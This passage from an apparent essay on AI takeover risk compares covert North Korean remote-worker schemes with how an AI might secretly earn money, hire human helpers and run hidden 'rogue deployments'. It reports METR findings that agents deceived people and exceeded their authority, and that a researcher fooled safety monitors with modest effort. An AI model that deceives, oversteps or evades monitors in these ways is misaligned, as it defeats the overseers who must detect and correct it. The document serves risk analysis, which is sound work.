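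Human helpers are cheap. Knoot received $15,100, about 6 percent of what the firms paid, and the Wangs and four others shared nearly $700,000, about 14 percent. In another case, two helpers made at least $3,450 and $4,500 from a scheme that brought in about $1.28 million, according to the Justice Department. Christina Chapman did better, earning $176,850 in one of the largest schemes prosecutors have charged (Fortune, 2025). An AI that needed human allies might be able to hire them just as cheaply. But police can search an ally's home, and the ally can be sentenced to prison, as Kejia Wang was, for nine years.

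The employers paid for real work, and some may have been happy with it until they learned who had done it. They then had to check every system the worker had accessed, which cost Knoot's victims more than $500,000, twice what they had paid in wages. Work under a false identity can therefore harm employers, who find out only later.

Some of the workers also stole. In early 2024, one of the Wangs' associates took restricted military data from a Californian company that makes equipment using AI. The FBI has also reported threats by workers to publish company data unless they were paid, and death threats against former managers. A job gives the worker access that an outside hacker would have to break in to get, so earning money this way can be a step towards stealing it.

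The employers also could not tell what the money was for. The FBI estimates that 85 to 90 percent of the workers' earnings goes to the North Korean government.

The parallel with AI has limits. North Korea protects its workers, and most of them are beyond the reach of American police. An AI depends on computers that somebody else may control and could switch off, and it would have more trouble with anything that requires a body. But an AI can add copies whenever it can pay for them, while a person can do only a few jobs at once.

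We also know only about the schemes that investigators found. Others may have lasted longer or made more money, so we can't use the table to estimate how likely a scheme is to stay secret. North Korea's income shows that covert workers can earn a great deal. But North Korea already has territory, an army and nuclear weapons, so its income is weak evidence about what an AI without these could do with the money.

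### When only the intention is hidden

Each of the three arrangements leaves different evidence for investigators. People who secretly sell an AI's work can open accounts and sign contracts in their own names, and their business may look like any other. Their main weakness is that anyone who knows the secret can reveal it, so in Tegmark's story the whole Omega Team has to keep quiet for years.

An AI working under cover has no such colleagues to betray it, but it has to hide much more. It must keep clients from learning that it is an AI, platforms from connecting its accounts, and the owners of its computers from wondering what the machines are running. In 2024, METR thought that if AIs with expert hacking skills ran hidden groups of computers, the authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down all of them.

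METR rated the agents it studied inside AI companies in 2026 as less capable. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from a company actively looking for it, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. This is compatible with the earlier judgement, which was about more skilled AIs that had already escaped. METR also expects such deployments to become much harder to stop as AI improves.

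When AIs work openly for their owners, there is much less to discover. The customers know that an AI is doing the work, and the developer knows that the copies are one model. The money goes to the operator, who can account for it. Only the AI's intention is hidden, and a bank or tax office can't find that in its records.

People would have to look for signs that an AI aims to gain power in what it does and writes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the reasoning the models write out before they act. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish them or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

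METR's supporting evidence includes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list it continues to update. The list has 44 real cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to deceive someone.

METR also thought that monitoring the models' written reasoning would probably work, because the most advanced models depended on that reasoning for hard tasks. The companies' monitoring was less reliable in practice. One METR researcher played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher kept private notes, which an AI that has to plan in writing couldn't easily do. If the monitors had also covered those notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

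The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. They could also remove private information from the report. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. Its assessment ended in March, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Even a perfect record wouldn't rule out an AI following Karnofsky's waiting strategy. But the agents METR studied don't seem that patient. They often cheated just to finish a task, and people noticed. Every copy of a waiting AI would have to resist the temptation to cheat on every job for years.
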